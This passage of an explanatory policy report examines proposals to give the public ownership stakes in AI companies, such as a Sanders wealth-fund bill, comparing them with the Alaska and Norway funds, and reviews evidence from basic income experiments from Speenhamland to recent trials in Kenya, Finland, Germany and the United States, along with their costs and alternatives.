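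Sanders also says the public cannot lose money, because the government would not pay for the shares. The public could not lose money on the purchase, but a household that had come to rely on $1,020 a year would still lose income if the payment fell to $510.

### How Alaska and Norway protect their funds

Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, apparently without reducing overall employment. The money comes from its Permanent Fund, which Schena values at $91 billion. A 1976 constitutional amendment sends at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and similar income into the fund, and politicians cannot spend this principal without another amendment. But they can spend the fund's earnings, which pay for the dividend, by an ordinary vote. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend money because the state was short of revenue, and the state's supreme court upheld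 the veto. Alaskans received $3,284 each in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

A federal AI fund would be easier to raid than Alaska's principal, since Congress can change an ordinary law by passing another one. Sanders's bill only authorises the yearly payments, so each Congress would decide again whether to make them and how much to spend on public services instead. Alaska limits yearly withdrawals to 5 per cent of its fund's average value over five years, which softens the effect of a market crash. Sanders's bill averages the value over a single year, so most of a crash would reach households quickly.

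Norway's fund is worth more than $2 trillion and pays no dividends to individuals. The government puts its oil and gas income into the fund, and the central bank invests it abroad under rules set by the finance ministry. As a guideline, the government spends about 3 per cent of the fund's value a year, roughly the return it expects after inflation. Parliament could abandon this limit at any time, so the fund's main protection is the large parties' agreement to keep the limit.

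Both funds also turn income from one risky industry into shares in thousands of other companies. Sanders's fund would hold only AI companies, as if Norway had kept all its savings in oil. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) points out that canals, railways and the early internet all attracted too much investment before prices crashed. Investing in other industries as well would reduce this risk, but the fund would have to sell some AI shares and lose the votes that come with them.

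### Other ways to spread ownership

Sam Altman proposed a broader fund in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Every large company would pay 2.5 per cent of its value each year in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5 per cent of the value of their land in cash. He calculated that after a decade the fund could give every American adult about $13,500 a year, if the value of companies and land roughly doubled. Transferring half of a company would take about 27 years at this rate, so owners would have time to adjust. Because the tax would apply to every large company, the government would not have to decide which ones count as AI companies. The land tax would be hard to avoid because land cannot be moved abroad.

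Altman's recent offers are much smaller. He told Sanders in June that he supported public shareholding but not a 50 per cent stake. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) describes a proposal for the leading companies to give the government 5 per cent stakes. OpenAI had suggested a Public Wealth Fund in April, and Anthropic has proposed national funds with stakes in AI. Five per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic together would be worth about $138 billion at recent valuations. If a fund paid out 5 per cent of that each year, every American would receive about $20 a year.

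Donald Trump also prefers voluntary stakes. Bearer-Friend and Polcz consider such deals a form of corruption, in which companies exchange shares that may carry no votes for weaker regulation. Zuckerman (2026) also suspects that the companies want protection from regulation, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* Nobody has published the terms of a deal, but a company offering a 5 per cent stake has an obvious reason to want something in return.

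Under the windfall clause, which researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed in 2020, AI companies would make a binding commitment to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits, rather than shares. They would sign before anybody knew which of them would earn that much. Signing costs a company little now because it will probably never have to pay. If the threshold were 1 per cent of world output, a company would owe nothing until it earned about $1.2 trillion a year, roughly four times NVIDIA's present operating profit. Five companies earning $1 trillion each would also owe nothing. A company that did owe money might have enough power to refuse to pay.

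Individual accounts would give people shares of their own. Dario Amodei has suggested universal capital accounts, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wants to put AI shares into Trump Accounts, which start with $1,000 of public money for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. A $7 trillion fund divided among individual accounts would give each person about $20,400 in shares. A later government would find it harder to take these shares than to cut a dividend. But people short of money might sell early, as many Russians did with the vouchers they received when their government privatised state companies in the 1990s. Millions of small shareholders would also struggle to coordinate their votes.

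Another version would give people equity in a model in proportion to the data they contributed. RadicalxChange, a group that promotes new forms of shared ownership, describes a memo that proposed this, with Amodei's notes in the margins. The idea fits the argument that AI companies owe the public for using its writing and pictures. But the value of each person's data would be very hard to measure, and people who had published little would receive little, however badly AI affected their work.

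Freeman, who wrote about owning the robots, prefers that workers own shares in their employers. In an American employee stock ownership plan, a trust buys shares for the staff, often with a loan that the company repays from its earnings. If an insurer with such a plan saves money by using AI, its staff receive part of the saving as owners, even if competition erodes AI suppliers' profits. But the plans do nothing for young people whom employers never hire. They also tie a worker's savings and job to the same company, so a worker can lose both if it goes bankrupt.

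### Valuation and the law

Most wealth taxes require officials to estimate what private companies are worth. Paying the tax in shares largely avoids this, because half of the shares is half of the company, whatever the company is worth. The Treasury would still have to value private companies to set the yearly payment, and if it overestimated their value, it would promise people money that the fund didn't have.

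The legal objections are more serious. Shareholders could argue that the government was taking their property, for which the Constitution would require it to pay fair market value. Paying $7 trillion for the shares would defeat the purpose. Shareholders could also call the transfer a direct tax, which Congress must divide among the states by population. California has about 12 per cent of Americans but a much larger share of the AI companies, so no tax on those companies could meet that condition.

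Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that Congress may collect taxes in things other than cash. They cite a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The case supports payment in kind, but it did not involve a government taking half of the votes in a company. They also argue that the rule on direct taxes is unclear. The courts would have to settle both questions, probably before anyone received a payment.

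### Would companies still invest?

A one-time stake need not discourage later investment, because the fund and the other shareholders would share both the costs and the gains. But Sanders's tax would recur whenever a company issued more shares, because the company would have to give the fund an equal number for free.

Suppose a company is worth $200 billion and the fund owns half of it. The company sells $10 billion of new shares to investors and is then worth $210 billion. The fund still owns half, which is now worth $105 billion, and the extra $5 billion comes from the earlier private shareholders. If the company spends the $10 billion on a data centre, the data centre must be worth more than $20 billion for those shareholders to gain. Under this rule, Anthropic's public offering would have moved about $41 billion of value to the fund.

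Companies could avoid the problem by borrowing or by reinvesting profits, but the developers that most need money have little profit to reinvest. They would also need twice as much stock to pay employees in shares. Congress could exempt new shares sold at full price, though the fund's stake would then fall below half. The $200 million threshold would also give a start-up with $199 million in sales a strong reason to stop growing.

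Bearer-Friend and Polcz think AI is profitable enough to withstand the tax, though they admit that any prediction is speculative. Critics quoted by The Center Square expect companies to leave the country. The bill would tax many companies that moved their headquarters abroad but kept their American managers or shareholders, though it could not stop founders from starting new companies abroad.

### A government that owns what it regulates

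Public ownership could make a government reluctant to regulate. If a safety rule reduced the value of AI companies by 10 per cent, the yearly payment would fall by about $100 a person, and voters might blame the rule. Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026) make this objection from the left in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*. They argue that the Norwegian fund's oil shares have not made oil companies greener. That is a weak comparison, because the fund is not allowed to hold more than 10 per cent of any company's votes. Equinor is a better example, since the Norwegian state directly owns two-thirds of it and it has kept looking for oil.

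The American Action Forum worries about nearly the opposite, that directors free to ignore profit will pursue political aims. The bill gives the directors public duties, but it also gives voters a payment that rises with share prices. Which mattered more would depend on who was in power.

Nathan Sanders and Schneier would separate the two aims by raising money through taxes and building publicly run AI models that private companies would have to match. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss public model, but they concede that it doesn't seriously compete with the best commercial ones. Until a public model does, companies will face little pressure to match it. Giving the fund non-voting shares would be simpler and would keep officials out of the boardroom, but the government would still profit from weak regulation.

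The bill would also give one commission seats on the boards of rival companies throughout the industry. It forbids the commission to coordinate competitors, but American Action Forum asks how anyone could enforce that ban when every public director has the same goals. When one party controls both houses of Congress, its leaders would draw up all the lists of candidates, including those for the other party's seats. The president could dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. That may not protect them much, since in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove similarly protected members of other agencies while their lawsuits continued.

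Supporters can fairly answer that the government is already buying stakes in companies, and with fewer safeguards. Schena counts 30 deals worth $27 billion since January 2025. Fortune (2026) notes that these stakes have none of the special oversight that Congress created for the 2008 bank rescue. Sanders's commission would at least have to publish its votes every quarter.

A government funded by AI dividends would depend less on its taxpayers, which is the danger Drago and Laine see in oil states. Paying the money directly to people gives them a reason to defend the payments, but Alaska's governor still cut the dividend when the state needed cash. Shares held in people's own names would be safer from budget cuts, provided the courts still protected small owners' property.

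## What basic income experiments have found

A basic income is a regular cash payment that people receive whether or not they work, and a universal basic income goes to everyone. Critics expect it to make people work less and to let employers pay less, because the basic income makes up the difference. English critics raised both objections to a much older scheme.

### Topping up wages under the Poor Law

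Under the Poor Law, each English parish taxed property to support its own poor. In May 1795, when bread was very expensive, magistrates meeting at Speenhamland in Berkshire drew up a scale of minimum incomes. When a large "gallon" loaf cost a shilling, a labourer was to have 3 shillings a week for himself and 1s 6d each for his wife and children. The amounts rose with the price of bread. If his earnings fell short, the parish paid the rest. Many parishes in the south and east of England did something similar, though often only in bad years or for large families.

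A labourer with a wife and two children was due 7s 6d on this scale. If he earned 6 shillings, the parish added 1s 6d. If he worked harder and earned 7 shillings, it added only 6d, so he gained nothing. He also lost nothing if the farmer cut his pay to 5 shillings. In theory, the scheme removed the labourer's reason to earn more and the farmer's reason to pay more.

A royal commission concluded in 1834 that this had happened. Nassau Senior wrote much of its report, shortly before he made his mistaken argument about the last hour of the mill day. Parliament responded with a law meant to end payments to able-bodied people outside the workhouse.

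Historians have since rejected much of the commission's case. In 1963 Mark Blaug argued that it had confused cause and effect, because parishes paid allowances where wages were already low and farm work was scarce in winter. George Boyer's history of the Poor Law (1990) added another cause, the loss of women's earnings from spinning at home in farming counties, which the cotton machines had helped to bring about. Farmers also liked the allowances because other ratepayers helped to support their labourers until the harvest. Boyer did find that child allowances raised the birth rate, as critics had said. But Gregory Clark and Marianne Page found no economic gains from the cuts after 1834.

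The Berkshire scale was still badly designed, because it took back every extra penny a labourer earned. Modern experiments have taken back less, and some take back nothing.

### The American trials of 1968 to 1982

In a negative income tax, a family with no earnings receives a guaranteed sum, and the government withdraws part of it as earnings rise. The American trials tested various guarantees and withdrawal rates. On average, according to *The negative income tax* (1981), the guarantee was about equal to the poverty line ($6,191 a year for a family of four in 1977), and the payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned. A family earning $4,000 would have received another $4,191. Unlike the Berkshire labourer, it would have kept half of any extra earnings.

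Munnell's *Lessons from the Income Maintenance Experiments* describes four trials. The first covered 1,357 households in declining cities in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Another covered 809 rural families in Iowa and North Carolina, and a third covered 1,780 black households in Gary, Indiana. The largest covered 4,800 families in Seattle and Denver and ran from 1971 to 1982. Researchers chose at random which families were offered income support, so the other families showed what would have happened without the offer.

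People worked less, but few stopped working. In two reviews from the 1980s, Philip Robins and Gary Burtless estimated that husbands cut their hours by 5 to 7 per cent, wives by 17 to 21 per cent and single mothers by 7 to 13 per cent. The percentage for wives is higher than for husbands partly because wives had worked fewer hours to begin with; both worked roughly 100 fewer hours a year.

Early results from Seattle and Denver also suggested that the payments broke up marriages, which weakened political support for the idea. Economists reanalyzed the data for a 1986 conference held by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston and the Brookings Institution, and found no consistent support for a large effect on marriage.

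Price and Song's *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance* later matched the Seattle and Denver families to social security records and found a more worrying result. After the payments had stopped, adults who had received them earned $1,800 a year less than the comparison group, and more of them applied for disability benefits. People who work less for a few years may lose experience and contacts that they never fully recover.

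### Finland's 2,000 unemployed

Finland's experiment changed how much people gained from working but left the income of those without work almost the same. In 2017 and 2018 the government paid €560 a month to 2,000 people chosen at random from those on minimum unemployment benefits. Taking part was compulsory, which avoided the bias of studying only volunteers. About 173,000 others on the same benefits formed the comparison group.

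*Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2021) explains that the €560 replaced benefits worth about the same after tax, but recipients kept it if they found a job. Somebody who left these benefits for a job paying €2,000 a month would normally gain only about €690 after taxes and lost benefits, but with the basic income the gain was €1,150.

This large improvement in the reward for work had hardly any effect. In the first year, recipients worked 1.5 days more than the comparison group's average of 49, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap grew to 6.6 days in the second year, but by then the government had tightened the rules on unemployment benefits, mainly for the comparison group, and nobody can separate the effect of the new rules from that of the basic income. Verho and colleagues point out that the scheme rewarded full-time jobs most, and that many of these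 people had little hope of getting one; a third had only a basic education.

The trial is better known for its results on well-being. According to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health and Kela's *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020), recipients reported less depression and loneliness and more trust in other people. But only 31 per cent of recipients and 20 per cent of the comparison group answered the phone survey, and contented recipients may have been more likely to respond.

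Prescription records do not have that weakness. In *Health effects of cash transfers*, Hämäläinen, Simanainen and Verho (2025) found that recipients' use of psychiatric drugs was 8 to 11 per cent lower. They think this was because of the extra money rather than freedom from job-search rules, since most recipients went on claiming unemployment benefits. Recipients' average income rose by 9 to 11 per cent, partly because the first payments happened to overlap with benefits owed from before the trial. *Lessons from the Finnish Basic Income Experiment*, by Salokangas, Sirniö and colleagues, reports that recipients' outcomes mostly returned to those of the comparison group once the payments ended.

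### Twelve years of payments in Kenya

In rural Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly has promised some villages a basic income for twelve years. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports on an experiment that divided 295 villages at random into four groups. Every adult in 44 villages gets about 75 US cents a day for the full twelve years. Adults in 80 villages got the same amount for two years, and those in 71 villages got about $500 in two quick instalments. The other 100 villages received nothing. Two of the researchers are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly, but the team had registered in advance which outcomes it would measure.

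Researchers surveyed the villages after nearly two years, when adults in all three paid groups had received about the same total. In the twelve-year villages, people spent fewer hours on paid farm work and more in their own businesses, so their total hours hardly changed. The number of businesses outside farming rose by a quarter. Across all businesses, revenue minus costs rose by more than half, not counting the family's own labour as a cost. Households consumed 5 per cent more, mostly food, and people reported less depression.

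The $500 payments had at least as much effect on business, but the two-year payments had much less. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to the cost of starting a business. A shop needs stock before it can earn anything, and the owner can buy it at once with a $500 payment. Someone expecting twelve years of income can save up for stock, often through a local savings club, and then keep investing. Two years of payments may run out just as the shop opens.

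Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*, studied a separate GiveDirectly programme, which made one-time payments of $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households. Each payment was about 75 per cent of a year's household income, according to the University of Oxford's *New study finds that cash transfers to pregnant women halve infant mortality*. Walker and colleagues report that deaths before the age of one fell by 48 per cent, 45 per cent more births took place in hospital, and women worked about half as much around the time of a birth. A study that measured only hours of work would have counted the mothers' rest as a negative effect. In the 2026 version, Walker and colleagues add that deaths largely returned to their earlier level after the payments ended.

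### $1,000 a month in Texas and Illinois

The most detailed recent American evidence comes from OpenResearch, a non-profit research group. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) followed 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low or modest incomes. From November 2020, 1,000 of them, chosen at random, received $1,000 a month for three years, while the other 2,000 received $50 a month. The larger payment raised the average household's income by about 40 per cent.

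In the latest version of the results, from January 2026, the payments lowered the share of people in work by 4.1 percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Households earned about 28 cents less for every extra dollar they received. People used the free time mostly for leisure.

Recipients' new jobs were no better on any of the measures, although supporters of basic income often hope that people will use the security to find better work. The data rule out an average gain in pay of more than 58 cents an hour. Recipients also took longer to find work, with spells out of work lasting 8.6 months on average instead of 7.8. They showed more interest in starting a business but did not clearly start more businesses.

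Reported spending rose by $284 a month, or 30 cents of each extra dollar. Savings barely changed, which leaves more than 40 cents of each dollar unexplained. Most of this was probably spending that people forgot or did not mention, as is common in surveys. Mental health and life satisfaction improved in the first year, but the improvement had gone by the second. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) found that parents spent more on their children and supervised them more closely. Their children did not do noticeably better at school.

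### Germany, Alaska and the smaller pilots

Germany's Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen paid €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021. According to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*, around 140,000 private donors funded the payments to 122 people. *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports that recipients did not withdraw from work, were in better mental health and gave nearly 8 per cent of the money to charity, family or friends.

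This result is closer to the American one than their summaries suggest. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) compared 107 of the recipients with 1,580 similar people, all of whom lived alone and were not unemployed at the start. Recipients reported working about 1.3 hours a week less, the same drop as in Texas and Illinois, but with so few recipients, the difference could have been due to chance. The study found no change in the share of people with jobs, but it could only rule out changes of more than 5 percentage points, so it might have missed a fall as large as the American one.

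Alaska has paid a dividend for more than forty years, and it is not a trial, because nearly every resident qualifies. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a combination of other states whose employment had followed a similar path before the dividend began. According to Bernhard and colleagues, they found that the dividend did not change the share of Alaskans with jobs but raised the share working part-time by 1.8 percentage points. Overall employment may have held steady because Alaskans spend the money locally, which creates jobs and offsets any loss of interest in working. A trial with a few recipients scattered across a city would not detect this effect. But the dividend is small ($1,606 in 2019), and almost nobody could live on it.

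Many American cities have run their own pilots. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, counts at least 122 between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 randomised trials with published results on jobs, employment rose by 0.8 percentage points on average, but only four had 500 or more people in the group receiving payments. Pilots that rely on surveys could also miss much of a fall in employment. In the OpenResearch study, employment fell by 2.3 points in surveys and 6.6 in employers' records.

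The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) concludes that cash strengthens employment, because full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60 per cent of the programmes it reviewed. The group campaigns for such payments, and its review includes participants' own accounts and programmes without random assignment. The lack of random assignment is a serious weakness, since many pilots ran while America was recovering from the pandemic and people who got no cash were also going back to work.

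| | Work | Income | Health | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1968–82 | Hours down 5–7% for husbands, 17–21% for wives | Later earnings down $1,800 a year in Seattle and Denver | no figure | no figure |
| Finland | 1.5 extra days in the first year, possibly chance | Average income up 9–11% | Psychiatric drug use down 8–11% | no figure |
| Kenya, twelve-year villages | Same total hours, more self-employment | Business revenue minus costs up by over half | Less depression | Up 5%, mostly food |
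| Texas and Illinois | Employment down 4.1 points, hours down 1.3 a week | Household income, without the payments, down about $3,200 a year | Better mental health in the first year only | Up $284 a month, probably more |
| Germany | No clear change in employment, hours down 1.3 a week, possibly chance | no figure | Better mental health | Nearly 8% of the money given away |
| Alaska | Employment unchanged, part-time work up 1.8 points | no figure | no figure | no figure |

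### Why the results differ

Larger payments seem to reduce work more, at least in rich countries. Vivalt and colleagues cite two trials that found no effect on employment, one paying new mothers $333 a month and the other paying $400 a month in Chelsea, Massachusetts. A person can use $400 to help with the bills, but $1,000 may be enough to let them leave a bad job or turn down extra shifts.

Poverty explains the results in Kenya better than the size of the payments, which were equal to about 15 per cent of all spending in similar villages. In the study area, 85 per cent of households had gone hungry at least once in the previous year, and only 13 per cent had a bank account. Many people probably had an idea for a business but no money to start it, so a small sum allowed them to earn more. The same sum would start few businesses in Chicago. Poverty seems to matter within America too, since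 recipients with incomes above the poverty line reduced their earnings more than poorer recipients did.

In theory, withdrawing the payment as people earn more discourages work. Families in the 1970s experiments lost 50 cents of payment for each dollar they earned, while the OpenResearch recipients lost nothing. Yet the husbands in those families and the OpenResearch recipients cut their hours by similar percentages. This is weak evidence because the two groups lived fifty years apart. Finland's experiment is a better test because it sharply reduced withdrawal without giving more to people who stayed out of work. Employment there hardly changed.

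Payments that people get only if they work can have a clearer effect on employment. Studies cited by Vivalt and colleagues found that the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up low American wages, raised employment among single mothers. In New York, a similar payment to adults without children raised employment by 2 to 3 percentage points. A stronger reward for working therefore seems to help people who can find work, but many of the unemployed Finns could not find any.

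How long people expect the money to last also changes what they do with it. The clearest evidence comes from Kenya, where the twelve-year and two-year villages had received the same amount when the researchers compared them. In Texas and Illinois, the effect on work grew during the second and third years, then seemed to shrink as the payments neared their end and people looked for jobs again. People on a permanent payment would not have that reason to return to work. But some people may have used the three years to take time off they would otherwise have taken later, which would make a temporary scheme look worse than a permanent one.

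Economic theory predicts that people who receive payments for three years will save about 90 per cent of the money and spend only about $95 a month more. The OpenResearch recipients spent nearly all of the money as they received it. If people treat temporary payments as ordinary income, a three-year trial may be a better guide to a permanent scheme than the theory implies.

### What a trial cannot test

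Most of these trials used outside money to pay a small number of people. The German trial's analysis included 107 recipients in a country of more than 80 million, so the payments could not affect German wages, prices or taxes. A national scheme would affect all three.

A basic income for everybody could raise or lower wages. Workers could afford to wait for a better offer, so employers would have to pay more for unpleasant jobs. But some people might accept lower pay because they no longer depended on it entirely, as the critics of the Poor Law feared. Bernhard and colleagues show that both outcomes are possible in a standard model of job search. In the Kenyan villages, where every adult received money, wages in farming and building rose. People there were moving into their own businesses, which may not happen in a rich country.

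How much a basic income raises prices depends on whether sellers can supply more. Banerjee and colleagues found no clear rise in consumer prices in nearby markets, though their estimates were too rough to rule one out. But villagers estimated that their land had risen in value by more than the total they had received. Some of the increase came from new buildings, and some probably came from treated villages becoming better places to live. Most of the villagers owned land, so they shared in this gain. In the OpenResearch study, however, about 79 per cent of participants rented their homes. If every tenant in Dallas had an extra $1,000 a month, landlords could take part of it by raising rents.

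These experiments also leave out taxpayers, so they can show how people respond to receiving $1,000 a month but not how others respond to paying for it. Voters or politicians may later cut the payments, as Alaska's governor did.

None of the trials took place in a society short of jobs. Most of the OpenResearch recipients could find work, and those who stopped had usually chosen to. People whose occupation has disappeared may feel very differently about the free time. Many of the Finnish recipients had been out of work for a long time, which is closer to that situation, but most people around them still had jobs. A fall in hours would also matter less if machines could do the missing work. The main question would then be whether the payment was enough to live on, and $12,000 a year is only about three-quarters of the American poverty line for a person living alone.

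### What $1,000 a month would cost

America has about 270 million adults. Paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost $3.24 trillion, about a tenth of national income. The federal government spent about $7 trillion in the 2025 financial year and collected about $5.2 trillion, so it was already borrowing about $1.8 trillion. The payments would raise its spending by nearly half and cost more than the personal income tax brings in. The AI tax in the Casar bill would cover about a thousandth of the cost.

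The $3.24 trillion total exaggerates the burden, because most people would both receive the payment and help to pay for it. A flat tax on $20 trillion of income would raise that amount at a rate of 16.2 per cent.

| Yearly income | New tax | Payment | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $12,000 | +$12,000 |
| $40,000 | $6,480 | $12,000 | +$5,520 |
| $74,000 | $11,990 | $12,000 | about $0 |
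| $100,000 | $16,200 | $12,000 | −$4,200 |
| $300,000 | $48,600 | $12,000 | −$36,600 |

The amount that moves from richer to poorer people is therefore much smaller than $3.24 trillion. But the tax would be added to existing taxes and would take 16 cents of every extra dollar, even from people who gained overall. Each person would receive or pay the same net amount as under a negative income tax with a $12,000 guarantee and a withdrawal rate of 16.2 per cent, so a universal payment, net of the tax, also falls as earnings rise.

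If people worked less, they would pay less tax. Vivalt and colleagues put the lost revenue at about 4 cents for each dollar paid out, and Bernhard and colleagues at about 7.5 cents. At those rates, a national scheme would lose another $130 billion to $243 billion a year. This range is rough because neither study covered older or richer people or included the effect of the new tax on the people paying it.

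Cancelling other benefits would save some money, but food stamps, for example, cost only about $100 billion a year. It could also leave some of the poorest people worse off, because a disabled person may already receive more than $1,000 a month in benefits. Growth would help more. If AI doubled national income, the same payments would take a twentieth of it instead of a tenth, though people would probably then expect larger payments.

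### Wage insurance, guaranteed jobs and public services

Wage insurance is much cheaper than a basic income because it pays only people who have lost a job and taken one that pays less. If a bookkeeper earning $60,000 is replaced by software and finds work at $45,000, insurance that covers half of the loss would pay $7,500 a year for a limited time. America ran a wage insurance programme for workers over 50 who had lost their jobs to foreign trade, with a limit of $10,000 over two years. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that it got people back to work sooner and raised their total earnings.

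It would do nothing for young people whom employers never hire, and they seem to be the main losers from AI so far. It also helps only people who can find another job. In the 1820s it might have helped a weaver who could find work on a farm or a building site, but not the many who could find no work at all.

Under a job guarantee, the government offers paid work to anyone who wants it. Austria tried this from 2020 in Marienthal, a former textile village south of Vienna. After the village's mill closed in about 1930, a famous study found that the unemployed villagers borrowed fewer library books and walked more slowly, although they had more free time. In the recent trial, the employment service offered a job to everyone who had been out of work for a year or more. Lukas Lehner and Maximilian Kasy, who also worked on the German basic income study, found that the job guarantee nearly ended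 long-term unemployment in the village and gave participants more structured days and more contact with other people.

Marienthal is small, and a national programme would have to find useful work for millions of people. At $80,000 each, one job would cost as much as a $12,000 basic income for nearly seven people, though society would also get whatever the worker produces. If machines could do everything better, much of that work would exist only to keep people busy, but some people might still prefer it to a basic income.

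Public services such as schools and health care offer everybody the same thing, whatever they earn. They suit things that people cannot easily buy themselves. An American without health cover could spend most of a $12,000 basic income on insurance, since the average premium for one person in an employer's plan was about $9,300 in 2025. Cash lets people decide what they need most, but is of limited use where the service they need doesn't exist. The Kenyan mothers could spend their $1,000 on giving birth in hospital only because they could reach one.
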